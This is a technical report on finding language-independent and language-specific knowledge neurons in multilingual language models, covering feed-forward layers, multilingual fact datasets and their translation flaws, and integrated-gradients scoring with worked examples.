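# Language-independent and language-specific knowledge neurons in multilingual language models: how to detect them and what they show

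## What knowledge neurons are and how they can differ between languages

A knowledge neuron is a small unit inside a language model that contributes strongly when the model recalls one particular fact, such as the fact that Vienna is the capital of Austria. Many language models can recall the same fact in several languages. For example, they complete "The capital of Austria is" with "Vienna", the French "La capitale de l'Autriche est" with "Vienne", and the Finnish "Itävallan pääkaupunki on" with "Wien". These correct answers don't show whether the model uses the same neurons in every language, different neurons for each, or a mixture. A knowledge neuron is language-independent if researchers find it for the same fact in every language they test, and language-specific if they find it in only one.

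### Neurons in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. A stack of blocks, also called layers, updates these vectors in turn. Each block has two main parts. Self-attention moves information between positions, so the vector at the end of "The capital of Austria is" can carry information about "Austria". The feed-forward part then processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector. After the last block, the model converts a position's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

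Knowledge neurons sit in the feed-forward part, which computes

FFN(h) = f(hK)V

Here h is the vector that enters the layer, a row of d numbers. K is a matrix with d rows and m columns, and each column is a "key". Multiplying h by K gives m numbers, one per key, and each number measures how well h matches that key. The function f acts on each of these numbers separately. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. V is a matrix with m rows and d columns, and each row is a "value", a vector as long as h. (The formula leaves out constant bias terms.) If a₁ to aₘ are the numbers that come out of f, and v₁ to vₘ are the rows of V, the same formula reads

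FFN(h) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Each of the m terms belongs to one neuron, and aᵢ is that neuron's activation. The activation sets how much of the neuron's value vector the layer adds to the running vector. If neuron 7 has activation 2, the layer adds 2v₇. Setting the activation to zero removes that contribution, and doubling it makes the layer add 4v₇. Meta's Llama models compute each activation as a product of two terms, but the layer's output is still a weighted sum of value vectors.

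Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed reading the two matrices as keys and values in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. In their account, each key detects a pattern in the text, and its value promotes the tokens likely to come next. To test whether keys detect patterns, they sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer English model and collected the 25 text fragments that matched each key best. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. The fragments for a key mostly shared wording in the lower layers, such as a final "substitutes", and more often shared a topic in the upper layers, such as television shows.

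The second half of the proposal held only loosely, and only in the upper layers. The token that a value vector promoted most was the actual next token of the best-matching fragment in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% by chance. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value vector. So even if feed-forward layers are memories, a fact probably depends on several neurons, and each of those neurons probably has other uses.

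### From facts to knowledge neurons

To search for the neurons behind a fact, researchers write the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). They then give the model a fill-in-the-blank prompt that omits the object, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and count the model as knowing the fact if it predicts the right object. This is a weak test of knowledge because a model can often guess that a person with an Italian-sounding name was born in Italy, as Kassner, Dufter and Schütze note in *Multilingual LAMA* (2021), without having learned anything about that person.

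Dai, Dong and colleagues introduced the term "knowledge neuron" in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). They studied BERT, an English model with 36,864 neurons in 12 blocks of 3,072. They scored every neuron with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much an activation contributes to the probability of the correct answer. Then they kept the neurons that scored high for most paraphrases of the prompt, an average of about four per fact. For (Ireland, capital, Dublin) they list two, which both respond to sentences that state the fact. Their average activation was 5.77 on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" and −0.30 on a sentence that only mentions a "Dublin experience" in Ireland's "famed city".

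Despite their name, knowledge neurons may not store facts, because the score used to identify them measures only their influence on the answer. *Darkness Visible* (2026) raises this objection. Its replication of Dai and colleagues' method, on 20 prompts and at a single layer, found eight neurons that each ranked near the top for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers were as different as "Berlin" and "Jupiter". Switching off the 20 top-scoring neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average, but it should have lowered the probability if those neurons stored the facts. The paper compares these neurons to highway signs, which direct traffic without containing the destinations.

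The replication is small, and Dai and colleagues had reported nearly the reverse pattern in BERT, where two facts with different relations shared only 0.09 knowledge neurons on average. Still, the objection is a good reason to use "knowledge neuron" to mean only a neuron whose score passes a threshold, and to treat whether these neurons store facts as a separate question.

### What makes a model multilingual

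BERT is a masked model, trained to fill in hidden tokens from the words on both sides, so the blank in a prompt can be anywhere. GPT-style models and Llama predict each token from the tokens before it, so the answer has to come at the end of the prompt.

Either kind of model becomes multilingual mainly through its training text. mBERT keeps BERT's design but was trained on the 104 largest Wikipedias, and the left-to-right model mGPT covers 61 languages. In both, all languages share one set of weights and one vocabulary. The architecture doesn't reserve neurons for particular languages, so any specialisation by language arises in training. The same is true of mixture-of-experts models, in which each block contains many small feed-forward networks and uses only a few of them for any one token. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar,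 Ansell and Cohn, 2026) reports that frontier models have recently moved to this design.

A model's answers alone are weak evidence about that division. When Kassner and colleagues asked mBERT where various things were created, its most frequent answer was Japan in English, Germany in German, Italy in Italian and the Netherlands in Dutch, although the underlying facts were the same. They took this as a sign that mBERT does not store knowledge about entities independently of language, but a single store of facts could give the same result if the language of the prompt biases the answer after retrieval. Agreement between languages is just as ambiguous, because Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) found in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* that a model can answer consistently across languages without a shared representation of the fact, particularly when the languages use different scripts.

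### Three possible arrangements

In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) extended the search for knowledge neurons to mBERT and mGPT. Their method, AMIG (Architecture-adapted Multilingual Integrated Gradients), scores neurons on English and Chinese prompts for the same fact, and some neurons passed the threshold in both languages. They inferred that a single edit to such neurons can change a fact in all languages, for instance by correcting the capital of Tanzania from Dar es Salaam to Dodoma. Evidence from two languages only weakly supports a claim about all languages. In *One Mind, Many Tongues*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) presented a successor method, MATRICE, which covers seven languages, including English, French and Finnish.

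Finding some neurons in common between languages does not show that a model stores the fact only once. At least three arrangements are possible, and they would lead to different results if a researcher found the neurons for Austria's capital with the English prompt and switched them off, or edited the model so that the English answer became "Graz".

| Arrangement | Neurons found with the three prompts | English neurons switched off | Fact edited in English |
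|---|---|---|---|
| One shared set | The same | "Vienna", "Vienne" and "Wien" all become less likely, to a similar degree | The answer becomes "Graz" in all three languages |
| A separate copy per language | Different for each prompt | Only "Vienna" becomes less likely | French and Finnish keep "Vienne" and "Wien" |
| A shared core with language-specific parts | Partly the same | All three become less likely, "Vienna" the most | The change reaches French and Finnish weakly or only sometimes |

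The example works because the city has a different name in each language. English and French both spell "Paris" the same way, so a neuron that only promotes the token "Paris" would look like shared knowledge. For this reason, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, left out answers with identical spellings when they tested the arrangements directly. They trained one-billion-parameter models, each on English and one other language. For every fact, they switched off the 100 neurons that scored highest in one language and measured how far the correct answer's log-probability fell in the other. They also measured the fall from switching off the second language's own top 100 neurons. From both falls they subtracted the fall caused by switching off neurons for a different fact, then divided the first result by the second.

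The ratio would be near 1 if the languages shared the full set of neurons and near 0 if each had a separate copy. With a vocabulary fitted to the language pair, it was 0.56 for French and 0.33 for Arabic. Both values suggest the third arrangement, at least on average. But the ratio pools hundreds of facts, so a middling value could also arise if the model shares some facts completely and others not at all.

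Individual results are harder to interpret than they look in the table. Chen and colleagues also found pairs of neurons within one language where suppressing either neuron alone hardly affects the answer, but suppressing both lowers its probability sharply. So if the model still answers "Vienne" when the English neurons are suppressed, the reason may be that other neurons act as a backup, rather than that French has a separate copy of the fact.

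In the third arrangement, the language-specific parts might hold some of the fact itself, or they might convert between a particular language and a representation common to all languages, in which case there is only one copy of the fact. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes neurons that do this conversion by moving the model's internal vectors between language-specific regions and a shared semantic one. An English edit could then fail to appear in Finnish because the conversion goes wrong, even though there is no separate Finnish copy. Bandarkar and colleagues lean towards this view. They read recent work as showing that models encode most knowledge independently of language, with many exceptions among less common facts, and that inconsistent answers often come from faulty conversion in the first and last layers.

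In 2025, Anthropic asked much the same question about its Claude models, namely whether a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" run in parallel or whether there is "some cross-lingual core inside".

### Conflicting terms

Papers in this field use "language-independent" in two opposite senses. Chen and colleagues use it for neurons that several languages share, which Cao and colleagues call "language-agnostic". Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, use it for a fact that each language represents with its own neurons. They call facts represented by shared neurons "cross-lingual" and report both kinds in mBERT. The rest of this report uses the term as Chen and colleagues do.

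"Language-specific" can also be defined in more than one way. *MEMLA* (2024), a method for editing facts in several languages, counts a knowledge neuron as specific to English if it is found with the English prompt but not with the prompt in at least one other language. A neuron found in English and French but not in Finnish would then be English-specific and also French-specific. A narrower definition, under which the neuron must be found in one language and in none of the others tested, avoids this overlap. Under either definition, the label depends on which languages are tested, and a neuron common to English and French may drop out of the language-independent set when Korean is added.

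Many papers also use "language-specific neuron" for neurons that respond to a language regardless of the fact being expressed. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, fed models ordinary text in different languages, counted how often each neuron's activation rose above zero, and picked out those active mainly in one or two languages. "Language neuron" is a clearer name for these. A French language neuron responds to French text on any subject, whereas a French-specific knowledge neuron scores highly for one fact when the prompt is in French. The two are easy to confuse because a neuron that promotes French words in general also raises the probability of "Vienne", so it can pass the threshold for the prompt about Austria even if it has no connection to Austria.

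## Preparing facts and prompts in several languages

The search for knowledge neurons starts with a list of facts, each with a prompt and a correct answer in every language under study. The method scores neurons by their effect on the correct answer, so a mistake in the prompt or the answer changes which neurons it finds. Some mistakes also distort the comparison between languages. For example, a badly translated Finnish prompt can make a shared neuron look specific to English.

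### mLAMA and RML-LAMA

Many studies take their facts from mLAMA, a translation of the English dataset LAMA. It covers 53 languages and has 37,498 facts in English, across 43 relations such as birthplace, employer and capital. Each relation has one template per language, such as "[X] was born in [Y]", where [X] is the subject and [Y] the object. Kassner and colleagues built mLAMA by translating the templates with Google Translate and taking the names from Wikidata and Google's knowledge graph. Many names have no entry in other languages, so on average a language has only 43% of the facts.

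Cao and colleagues built RML-LAMA (Rephrased Multilingual LAMA) because a model may answer one wording of a question correctly and another wrongly. It covers only 7,849 facts and 8 relations, but includes every fact in all seven languages: Chinese, English, French, Finnish, Hungarian, Japanese and Korean. Its 171,741 prompts give each fact about four wordings in English and between two and three in Hungarian.

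If each fact is worded only one way, a neuron that responds to the word "capital" can look the same as a neuron tied to Austria's capital. Several wordings help to separate them, and MATRICE penalizes neurons whose scores vary between paraphrases. When Cao and colleagues used one prompt per fact instead of several, they found moderately less influential neurons. Suppressing or amplifying these neurons had 82.5% to 86.5% of the original effect, depending on the model.

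Claude 3 Opus wrote the paraphrases, using the English wordings and mLAMA's template as a guide. The example Cao and colleagues give of this process contains errors. It pairs "[X] was born in [Y]" with "[X] is originally from [Y]", which don't mean quite the same thing, and presents "[X] syntyi [Y]" as French when it is Finnish. The Finnish is also incomplete, because the place name needs an ending that means "in". When a paraphrase was low-quality, Cao and colleagues explained the fault to the model and had it try again, but this only helps when someone notices the fault.

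### Faulty templates

Google Translate received mLAMA's templates without any names in them, so it had little context for choosing between two meanings of a word. In Czech it rendered "capital" as "kapitál", which means money. Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, measured the effect on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Given a country, the model ranked the right capital first in 52% of cases with the faulty template and in 89% when Google Translate translated the whole sentence. The Finnish sample in Kassner and colleagues' paper has the same mistake, with "pääoma" (money) in place of "pääkaupunki" (capital city).

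Even a correct word may be ungrammatical with some names. French needs "à Chypre", "au Mexique" and "en Inde" where English uses "in" for all three, and a Russian template with a masculine verb is wrong for a woman such as the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya. Semenov and Sennrich compared templates with whole-sentence translations in nine languages. With the translations, the share of facts for which Llama 2 ranked the right answer first rose from 55% to 79% in Indonesian, from 59% to 77% in Vietnamese and from 58% to 67% in Czech, but barely changed in Spanish and Croatian. Better grammar explains only part of these gains, because Google Translate sometimes added a hint, such as that a title belongs to a film. When ChatGPT translated the sentences with fixed names, which left less room for hints, the Czech score rose only to 62% and the Croatian score fell.

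Kassner and colleagues found that template quality made little difference. Corrections by a native speaker raised mBERT's score in German from 18.1% to 19.4%. Across 14 languages, their machine-translated templates scored a point higher than the manual translations in *X-FACTR* (2020), a dataset that adjusts word endings to fit each name. But these results are for mBERT, and a left-to-right model may depend more on fluent wording. Accuracy is also an incomplete test, because a model might guess the right city from an ungrammatical prompt and still use different neurons than it would for a correct one.

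Translating whole sentences can also introduce errors. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a history question whose French version changed the period from 600–1450 C.E. to B.C.E. After an error like that, the two prompts are no longer about the same fact.

Word order causes a separate problem for left-to-right models, which predict the answer only from the text before it. In Japanese, Turkish and Hindi, the verb normally follows the object. If a researcher cuts the sentence just before the birthplace, the prompt contains the person's name but not the words for "was born", so it doesn't specify which fact to complete. RML-LAMA includes Japanese and Korean, which put the verb last, and three of the four models that Cao and colleagues tested process text from left to right. Researchers can reword most such sentences so that the answer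 comes last, but Semenov and Sennrich recommend that fluent speakers check the result.

### Answers that split into several tokens

mBERT's vocabulary contains "Hamburg" as one token, but the French "Hambourg" splits into "Ham" and "bourg". To get the French answer right, the model has to fill two blanks correctly. In mBERT, Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of −0.81 between accuracy and the number of tokens in the answers. Accuracy was much less closely related to the amount of training text, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.51.

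| Language | mBERT, all answers | mBERT, one-token answers | Number of one-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 16.94% | 15.27% | 1,675 |
| Afrikaans | 12.05% | 17.00% | 498 |
| Japanese | 1.34% | 15.34% | 126 |

mBERT seems to have almost no factual knowledge in Japanese when it is scored on all answers, but on one-token answers it does as well in Japanese as in Italian. The one-token score probably overstates its knowledge in Japanese, since the 126 Japanese answers that fit into one token are likely to be common names. Still, most of the gap between the two languages may come from the vocabulary and have little to do with stored facts.

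Splitting an answer into several tokens also complicates the search for neurons, because "the probability of the correct answer" becomes ambiguous. Kassner and colleagues average the log-probabilities of the tokens. Another option is to use only the first token, but it may not represent the answer well. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, point out that if "Tokyo" splits into "To" and "Kyo", the first piece has several meanings. A neuron that promotes "To" might have no connection with Japan. A larger vocabulary splits fewer names, but it improved agreement between languages only slightly when Ai and colleagues compared a model with a vocabulary of about 900,000 tokens to a similar one with 250,000.

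In masked models, the number of blanks in a prompt can be a clue to the answer. In their main analysis, Zhao and colleagues gave mBERT exactly as many blanks as the answer has tokens, which rules out every answer of a different length.

### Answers that a model can guess or copy

Some prompts contain their own answer, such as "Sega Sports R&D is owned by ___", where a model only has to repeat a word from the subject. Others contain a strong clue, such as a Korean name in a prompt about someone's native language. Zhao and colleagues found that these two kinds accounted for many of the facts mBERT got right without any apparent source in its training text. "Crime & Punishment originally aired on ___" is a better test because nothing in the title points to NBC.

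Kassner and colleagues report that mBERT's accuracy in English fell from 35.0% to 25.7% on a subset of LAMA that leaves out easily guessed facts. The neurons found for a guessable fact may implement a general shortcut, such as copying a name or linking Korean names to Korea. If that shortcut works in several languages, its neurons will look like language-independent knowledge neurons.

An answer spelled the same in every language has a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues found that English and Chinese shared fairly few active neurons on average, but had similar ones for certain facts, often because both languages used a token such as "Google". Company and organisation names are common in mLAMA. For the relation "is a member of", mBERT's two most frequent answers were FIFA and NATO in English, German and Italian. Kassner and colleagues describe its answers for this relation as rather stable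 across languages, but this stability is weak evidence of shared facts when the model can produce the same token each time. One remedy is to drop such answers, as von Rad and colleagues did.

### Facts the model does not know

Researchers can run attribution on a fact that the model gets wrong, because they supply the correct answer themselves. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" and gives "Canberra" a probability of only 0.001. The method scores each neuron by its effect on that 0.001, and some neurons will score higher than others. AMIG then divides each score by the total for its layer, which hides how small the effects were. It sets the threshold as a fraction of the highest score, so at least one neuron will normally pass.

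Chen and colleagues present this as a strength and argue that a low probability "does not hinder the accurate identification of knowledge neurons". The method may correctly find the neurons that affect the probability of "Canberra", but if the model doesn't know the fact, there is no reason to think those neurons have anything to do with it. They might only promote the names of Australian cities. Bandarkar and colleagues discard questions that a model gets wrong in every language, and call it "nonsensical" to look for the location of such facts.

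Researchers need to select facts that the model knows. Chen and colleagues excluded facts whose probabilities changed extremely strongly when they altered neurons, which they took as a sign that the model had not mastered those facts. Zhao and colleagues used the more direct method of checking the model's answers, and analysed only facts that mBERT predicted correctly, in the 30 languages where it did best.

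How many facts remain depends on what counts as a correct answer and on the number of languages. Kassner and colleagues found that mBERT averaged 17% accuracy on answers of several tokens when its output was limited to the possible objects for a relation, and 3% when any tokens in its vocabulary were allowed. If mBERT's 1.34% accuracy in Japanese carried over to RML-LAMA, it would correctly complete at most about 105 of the 7,849 facts in all seven languages.

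A filter this strict also probably skews the study toward famous facts, which may have appeared in the training data in every language. The model could share these facts across languages unusually well, or it could have learned them separately in each one. Either way, they would be a poor guide to rarer facts. For most purposes, it seems better to record the languages in which the model answers each fact correctly, compare neurons only between those languages, and report how many facts remain. The languages in which it fails can then serve as a contrast.

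### Harder questions: ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo

Two question sets from 2025 focus on facts that a model probably learned in one language. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) uses articles that exist in only one of 12 language editions of Wikipedia, such as the German article on Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt in German. Google's Gemini model wrote questions from these articles, and human annotators checked them, removed general-knowledge questions and added any context that a foreign reader would need. The set has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages.

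ECLeKTic tests whether a model that answers a question correctly in the original language can also answer it in another. Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best model overall in early 2025, did so in 65% of cases. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) reports that the newer Gemini 3 Flash answers 60.5% of the questions correctly in the other languages, compared with 44.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test assumes that a fact without a Wikipedia article in a language is also rare in the rest of that language's training text. This is plausible for a fact about a German voice actor, but it is hard to confirm when a model's training data is secret.

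*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) contains 500 questions in each of 31 languages, written by native speakers about topics of local interest. It also includes human and machine translations into and out of English, so researchers can measure the effect of translation separately. Machine translation lowered scores by 2% to 34%, depending on the model. Most models answered local questions better in the local language than in English, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so by 6 points.

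Both sets avoid the famous facts that make up most of what passes a strict filter, but few of their questions would pass one either. Bandarkar and colleagues found that GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model with 106 billion parameters, answered 9 of 383 ECLeKTic questions correctly in every language, 172 in none and 202 in some. No MultiLoKo question was answered correctly in all 31 languages. Both sets also consist of ordinary questions, so to score neurons, a researcher must choose one short answer for each question and decide how to treat the answer's tokens.

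### A checklist for one fact

For the fact (Austria, capital, Vienna) in English, French and Finnish, the checks would be:

1. **Spelling.** The three answers differ, but German also uses "Wien", so adding German would create a match with Finnish.
2. **Clues.** The word "Austria" doesn't contain the answer. To see whether the model favours Vienna anyway, run the prompt without the country, a comparison that Ai and colleagues also use.
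3. **Translation.** The Finnish prompt needs "pääkaupunki", not "pääoma", and "Itävallan" (Austria's), not "Itävalta" (Austria). For left-to-right models, the answer must come last.
4. **Paraphrases.** "Austria's capital city is" works. "The largest city in Austria is" has the same answer but asks for a different fact, so checking the model's answer won't catch the mistake.
5. **Tokens.** Count the tokens in each answer with the model's own vocabulary, and use the same rule for split answers in all three languages.
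6. **Knowledge.** Record whether the model gets each prompt right. If it fails in Finnish, compare only English and French, and don't count the missing Finnish neurons as evidence of a separate copy.

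## Scoring each neuron with integrated gradients

The next step is to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the probability of the correct answer. Dai and colleagues start by fixing the activation of one neuron while the model otherwise processes the prompt as usual. Let P(x) be the probability of the correct answer when they fix the activation at x. If the activation would normally be a, then P(a) is the model's ordinary probability for the answer, and P(0) is the probability with the neuron switched off. In BERT, they score neurons only at the position of the blank, where the model predicts the answer, so the score leaves out anything a neuron contributes at an earlier position, such as the word "Austria".

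### Why the gradient alone can mislead

The gradient P′(a) measures how fast the probability changes when the activation changes slightly. Computing it takes little compute, because one forward pass (computing the answer) and one backward pass (working back from the answer to the gradients) give the gradient for every neuron in the model. Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives a quick estimate of the neuron's contribution. The estimate is exact if P is a straight line, but a probability can't rise above 1, so the curve must flatten somewhere.

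Suppose P(x) = sigmoid(4x − 2), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the neuron's actual activation is 2.

| Activation x | Probability P(x) | Gradient P′(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.420 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.420 |
| 1.5 | 0.982 | 0.071 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.010 |

Switching the neuron off would cut the probability from 0.998 to 0.119. Gradient times activation is only about 0.02, which understates this effect because the neuron is saturated. It has already pushed the probability close to its maximum, so a small change in its activation makes almost no difference.

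A good scoring method should not miss a neuron like this, a requirement researchers call sensitivity. A Stanford course handout defines it for input features: if two inputs differ in only one feature and lead to different predictions, that feature must get a non-zero score. In a related notebook, Potts shows a toy model in which gradient times input scores a decisive feature 0, while integrated gradients scores it 1.

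Saturation is worst for the facts a model predicts most confidently, and it can distort a comparison between languages. Suppose the neuron above has an activation of 2 on the English prompt and 0.5 on the Finnish one, so that the model's prediction is nearly certain in English and uncertain in Finnish. Gradient times activation is 0.02 in English and 0.5 in Finnish. A threshold of 0.1 would make the neuron look specific to Finnish, although it contributes more in English.

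### The integral and the 20-step sum

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, avoids the problem by collecting gradients along the whole way from zero to the actual activation. The score is

Attr = a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation αa goes from 0 to a. The integral is the average gradient on the way, and multiplying it by a turns it into a total change. Substituting x = αa, so that dx = a dα, gives

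Attr = ∫₀ᵃ P′(x) dx = P(a) − P(0)

The last step uses the fundamental theorem of calculus. If only this neuron's activation changes, its score is exactly how much the probability of the correct answer would fall if the activation were set to zero. In the example, this is 0.998 − 0.119, or 0.878 when calculated from the unrounded probabilities. A neuron that lowers the probability of the correct answer gets a negative score. For the Finnish prompt, the score would be 0.381, so the neuron now passes a threshold of 0.1 in both languages.

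A computer can't evaluate the integral exactly, so Dai and colleagues approximate it with m = 20 steps:

Attr ≈ (a/m) × [P′(a/m) + P′(2a/m) + … + P′(a)]

For an activation of 2, the sum uses the gradients at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2.0, and comes to about 0.86. This is slightly too low because the sum takes the gradient at the far end of each step, which leaves out the steep slope at zero and includes the nearly flat slope at 2. Taking the gradient in the middle of each step would give 0.879 with 20 steps and 0.887 with five. The number of steps therefore matters less than where in each step the gradient is taken, at least for a curve as smooth as this one.

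### Moving one neuron or a whole layer

P(a) − P(0) is the probability lost by zeroing the neuron, so we could also compute the score by zeroing the neuron directly. That takes one extra forward pass, whereas the sum takes 20 forward and 20 backward passes. Integrated gradients saves work only if each pass scores many neurons at once.

In the formula that Dai and colleagues print, one neuron's activation changes while the rest of the model stays fixed. Their running time suggests that they instead changed all the neurons in a layer together. BERT has 36,864 neurons, so changing each one separately in 20 steps would take 737,280 passes per prompt. Dai and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, which would require about half a million passes per second, far more than their Nvidia V100 graphics processors could run. Changing all 3,072 neurons in a layer together takes only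 12 × 20 = 240 passes per prompt, or a realistic 160 or so per second. The same reasoning applies to the open-source replication *knowledge neurons*, which takes about a day on one good graphics processor to find and test the neurons for Dai and colleagues' entire dataset.

Moving a whole layer is also the standard form of the method. *Interpretability: Integrated Gradients is a decent attribution method* gives the general formula, in which the layer's vector of activations travels in a straight line from a baseline vector to its actual value. With a baseline of zero, the score of neuron j is

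Attrⱼ = aⱼ × ∫₀¹ (∂P/∂aⱼ)(αa) dα

where a is now the vector of all activations in the layer. The gradient for neuron j is taken while every other neuron in the layer is also at a fraction α of its normal strength. The scores in a layer add up to the probability lost by zeroing the entire layer, which gives researchers a simple way to check whether they used enough steps. But an individual score no longer has to equal the loss from zeroing that one neuron.

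Two neurons with activations x₁ and x₂ can replace each other if the model's probability is P = sigmoid(4(x₁ + x₂) − 2). When both activations equal 1, zeroing either neuron alone lowers P by only 0.117, because the other is still active, but zeroing both lowers it by 0.878. If integrated gradients scales each neuron from 0 to 1 separately, with the other held at 1, each scores 0.117. If it scales both together, each scores 0.439, half of the total drop.

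The difference is reversed when the probability depends on both neurons being active at once, as in P = x₁x₂ with both activations equal to 1. Setting either activation to zero makes the probability zero, so moving them separately gives each neuron a score of 1. Moving them together gives each a score of 0.5.

Whole-layer scoring is therefore better at finding backup neurons, like the pairs in which Chen and colleagues found that suppressing one neuron had little effect. However, switching off a single high-scoring neuron may have no visible effect. Credit also overlaps somewhat between layers, because each layer gets its own run. If zeroing layer 8 and zeroing layer 10 would each remove the same 0.8 of probability, the neurons in both layers receive credit for it.

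### Choosing a baseline

Zero is a convenient starting point but not necessarily a neutral one. Cao and colleagues argue that a neuron with zero activation still carries information. Similarly, a neuron with an activation of about 1.5 on almost any text may seem to contribute a lot to "Vienna" when compared with zero, although its activation has nothing to do with Austria. Setting thousands of neurons to zero together also puts the model in a state that ordinary text may never produce, and the gradients near the start of the path come from that state.

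With a baseline b in place of zero, the one-neuron score becomes P(a) − P(b). AMIG and MATRICE set b to the activation the neuron would have if part of the prompt were missing. For "The capital of Austria is", AMIG creates five altered prompts, each with one word replaced by a mask token in masked models or an end-of-sequence token in left-to-right models. MATRICE replaces one token at a time instead of one word.

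The formulas that Chen and colleagues print for AMIG are not consistent. Their integral multiplies the average gradient by the actual activation minus the baseline, which is correct. Their step-by-step sum multiplies it by the actual activation alone. Let a be the layer's activations on the full prompt and bᵢ its activations when word i is replaced. A corrected version, which matches the sum printed for MATRICE, is

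Sᵢⱼ = (aⱼ − bᵢⱼ)/N × Σₖ (∂P/∂aⱼ)(bᵢ + (k/N)(a − bᵢ)), for k = 1 to N

Attrⱼ = Σᵢ Sᵢⱼ / Σᵣ Σᵢ Sᵢᵣ

Here Sᵢⱼ is the score of neuron j when word i is replaced, N is the number of steps, and r runs over all neurons in the same layer. Captum, a widely used attribution library, also multiplies by the difference between the actual and baseline activations.

The mistake matters here because the baseline is not zero. If replacing a word leaves a neuron's activation unchanged, the neuron's score for that word should be zero. The printed sum instead gives the gradient times the activation, the measure that integrated gradients was meant to replace. The error may be only in the paper and not in the code that produced the results.

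Suppose the neuron from the earlier example has an activation of 2 on the full prompt, 1.9 without "The", 0.4 without "capital", 0.2 without "Austria", and 2 when either of the other words is missing. If only this neuron moves, the scores are:

| Word replaced | Baseline activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1.9 | 0.001 |
| capital | 0.4 | 0.596 |
| of | 2.0 | 0 |
| Austria | 0.2 | 0.766 |
| is | 2.0 | 0 |

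The total is 1.36, above the maximum probability of 1, because the score counts the neuron's dependence on both "capital" and "Austria" twice. This favours neurons that combine the subject with the relation, which is useful when looking for a fact. But a neuron that responds only to "capital" could still score 0.878, so the baseline doesn't separate fact neurons from relation neurons.

It removes neurons with a constant activation, but it may also remove some relevant ones. For example, in "Vienna is in Austria, and the capital of Austria is", replacing either "Austria" leaves the other in place, so the activation of a neuron that detects the country might barely change.

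The replacement tokens are also not equally neutral. Cao and colleagues justify using the mask token and the end-of-sequence token by saying that models learn to use both as substitutes for random tokens. This is true of the mask token in BERT, but an end-of-sequence token normally marks the end of a text. Placing one after "The capital of" may cause a left-to-right model to treat those words as a separate document. Replacing the last word, "is", is a particular problem if the method reads activations at that position. It then compares activations for "is" with activations for an end-of-sequence token, and many neurons are likely to differ for reasons unrelated to the fact.

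Dividing by the layer's total can also change the ranking. Scores may be negative, so a layer's total can be close to zero even when its individual scores are not. Suppose one layer has two neurons with scores of 0.30 and 0.20. Dividing by their total gives 0.6 and 0.4. If another layer has scores of 0.020, −0.010 and −0.005, the total is 0.005 and its first neuron gets a score of 4. That neuron now ranks first and sets the threshold for all the others, although its original score was a fifteenth of the highest score in the first layer. Dividing every score in the model by the same positive number would avoid this.

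### Keeping neurons that recur across paraphrases

Neurons that respond to a prompt's wording or grammar can also score high on that prompt. To filter these out, Dai and colleagues use several prompts for the same fact. For each prompt, they keep the neurons that score above 0.2 times the highest score. They then keep only the neurons that pass this threshold for more than a set share of the prompts, usually around 70%, which means at least seven out of nine.

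They applied this to 27,738 facts from ParaRel, an English dataset in which experts wrote different wordings for each relation. After they removed relations with fewer than four wordings, 34 relations remained, with an average of 8.63 wordings each. The method found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact.

This number is partly a product of the method. Dai and colleagues started with a required share of 70% for each relation and adjusted it in steps of 5 percentage points until the average number of neurons was between two and five. With this target, the method selects about four neurons, but that doesn't show that BERT uses about four to recall a fact.

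The comparison method ranks neurons by activation alone and adjusts the thresholds in the same way. It found 3.96 neurons per fact, and two facts shared 2.85 of them if they had the same relation and 1.92 if they had different relations. With integrated gradients, the overlap was 1.23 for the same relation and almost zero for different relations. Highly active neurons seem to be mostly general-purpose, and the gradient scores are much better at picking out neurons that differ from fact to fact. The remaining overlap within a relation suggests that some of the neurons respond to the relation itself, such as "capital of", rather than to a particular fact.

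The filter depends on well-chosen paraphrases. If every wording contains "capital", a neuron that responds to this word will pass. If the wordings vary too much, the neurons that pass may not be specific to the fact. The example code for *knowledge neurons* uses seven sentences to find neurons for the fact that Paris is the capital of France, including one about the location of the Eiffel Tower and one about France's most populous city. A neuron selected for all seven may simply promote the word "Paris".

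AMIG uses one prompt per language and therefore has no such filter. MATRICE replaces the yes-or-no filter with a continuous penalty. It calculates a neuron's average score across the paraphrases in one language and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation:

s = α₁ × mean − α₂ × standard deviation

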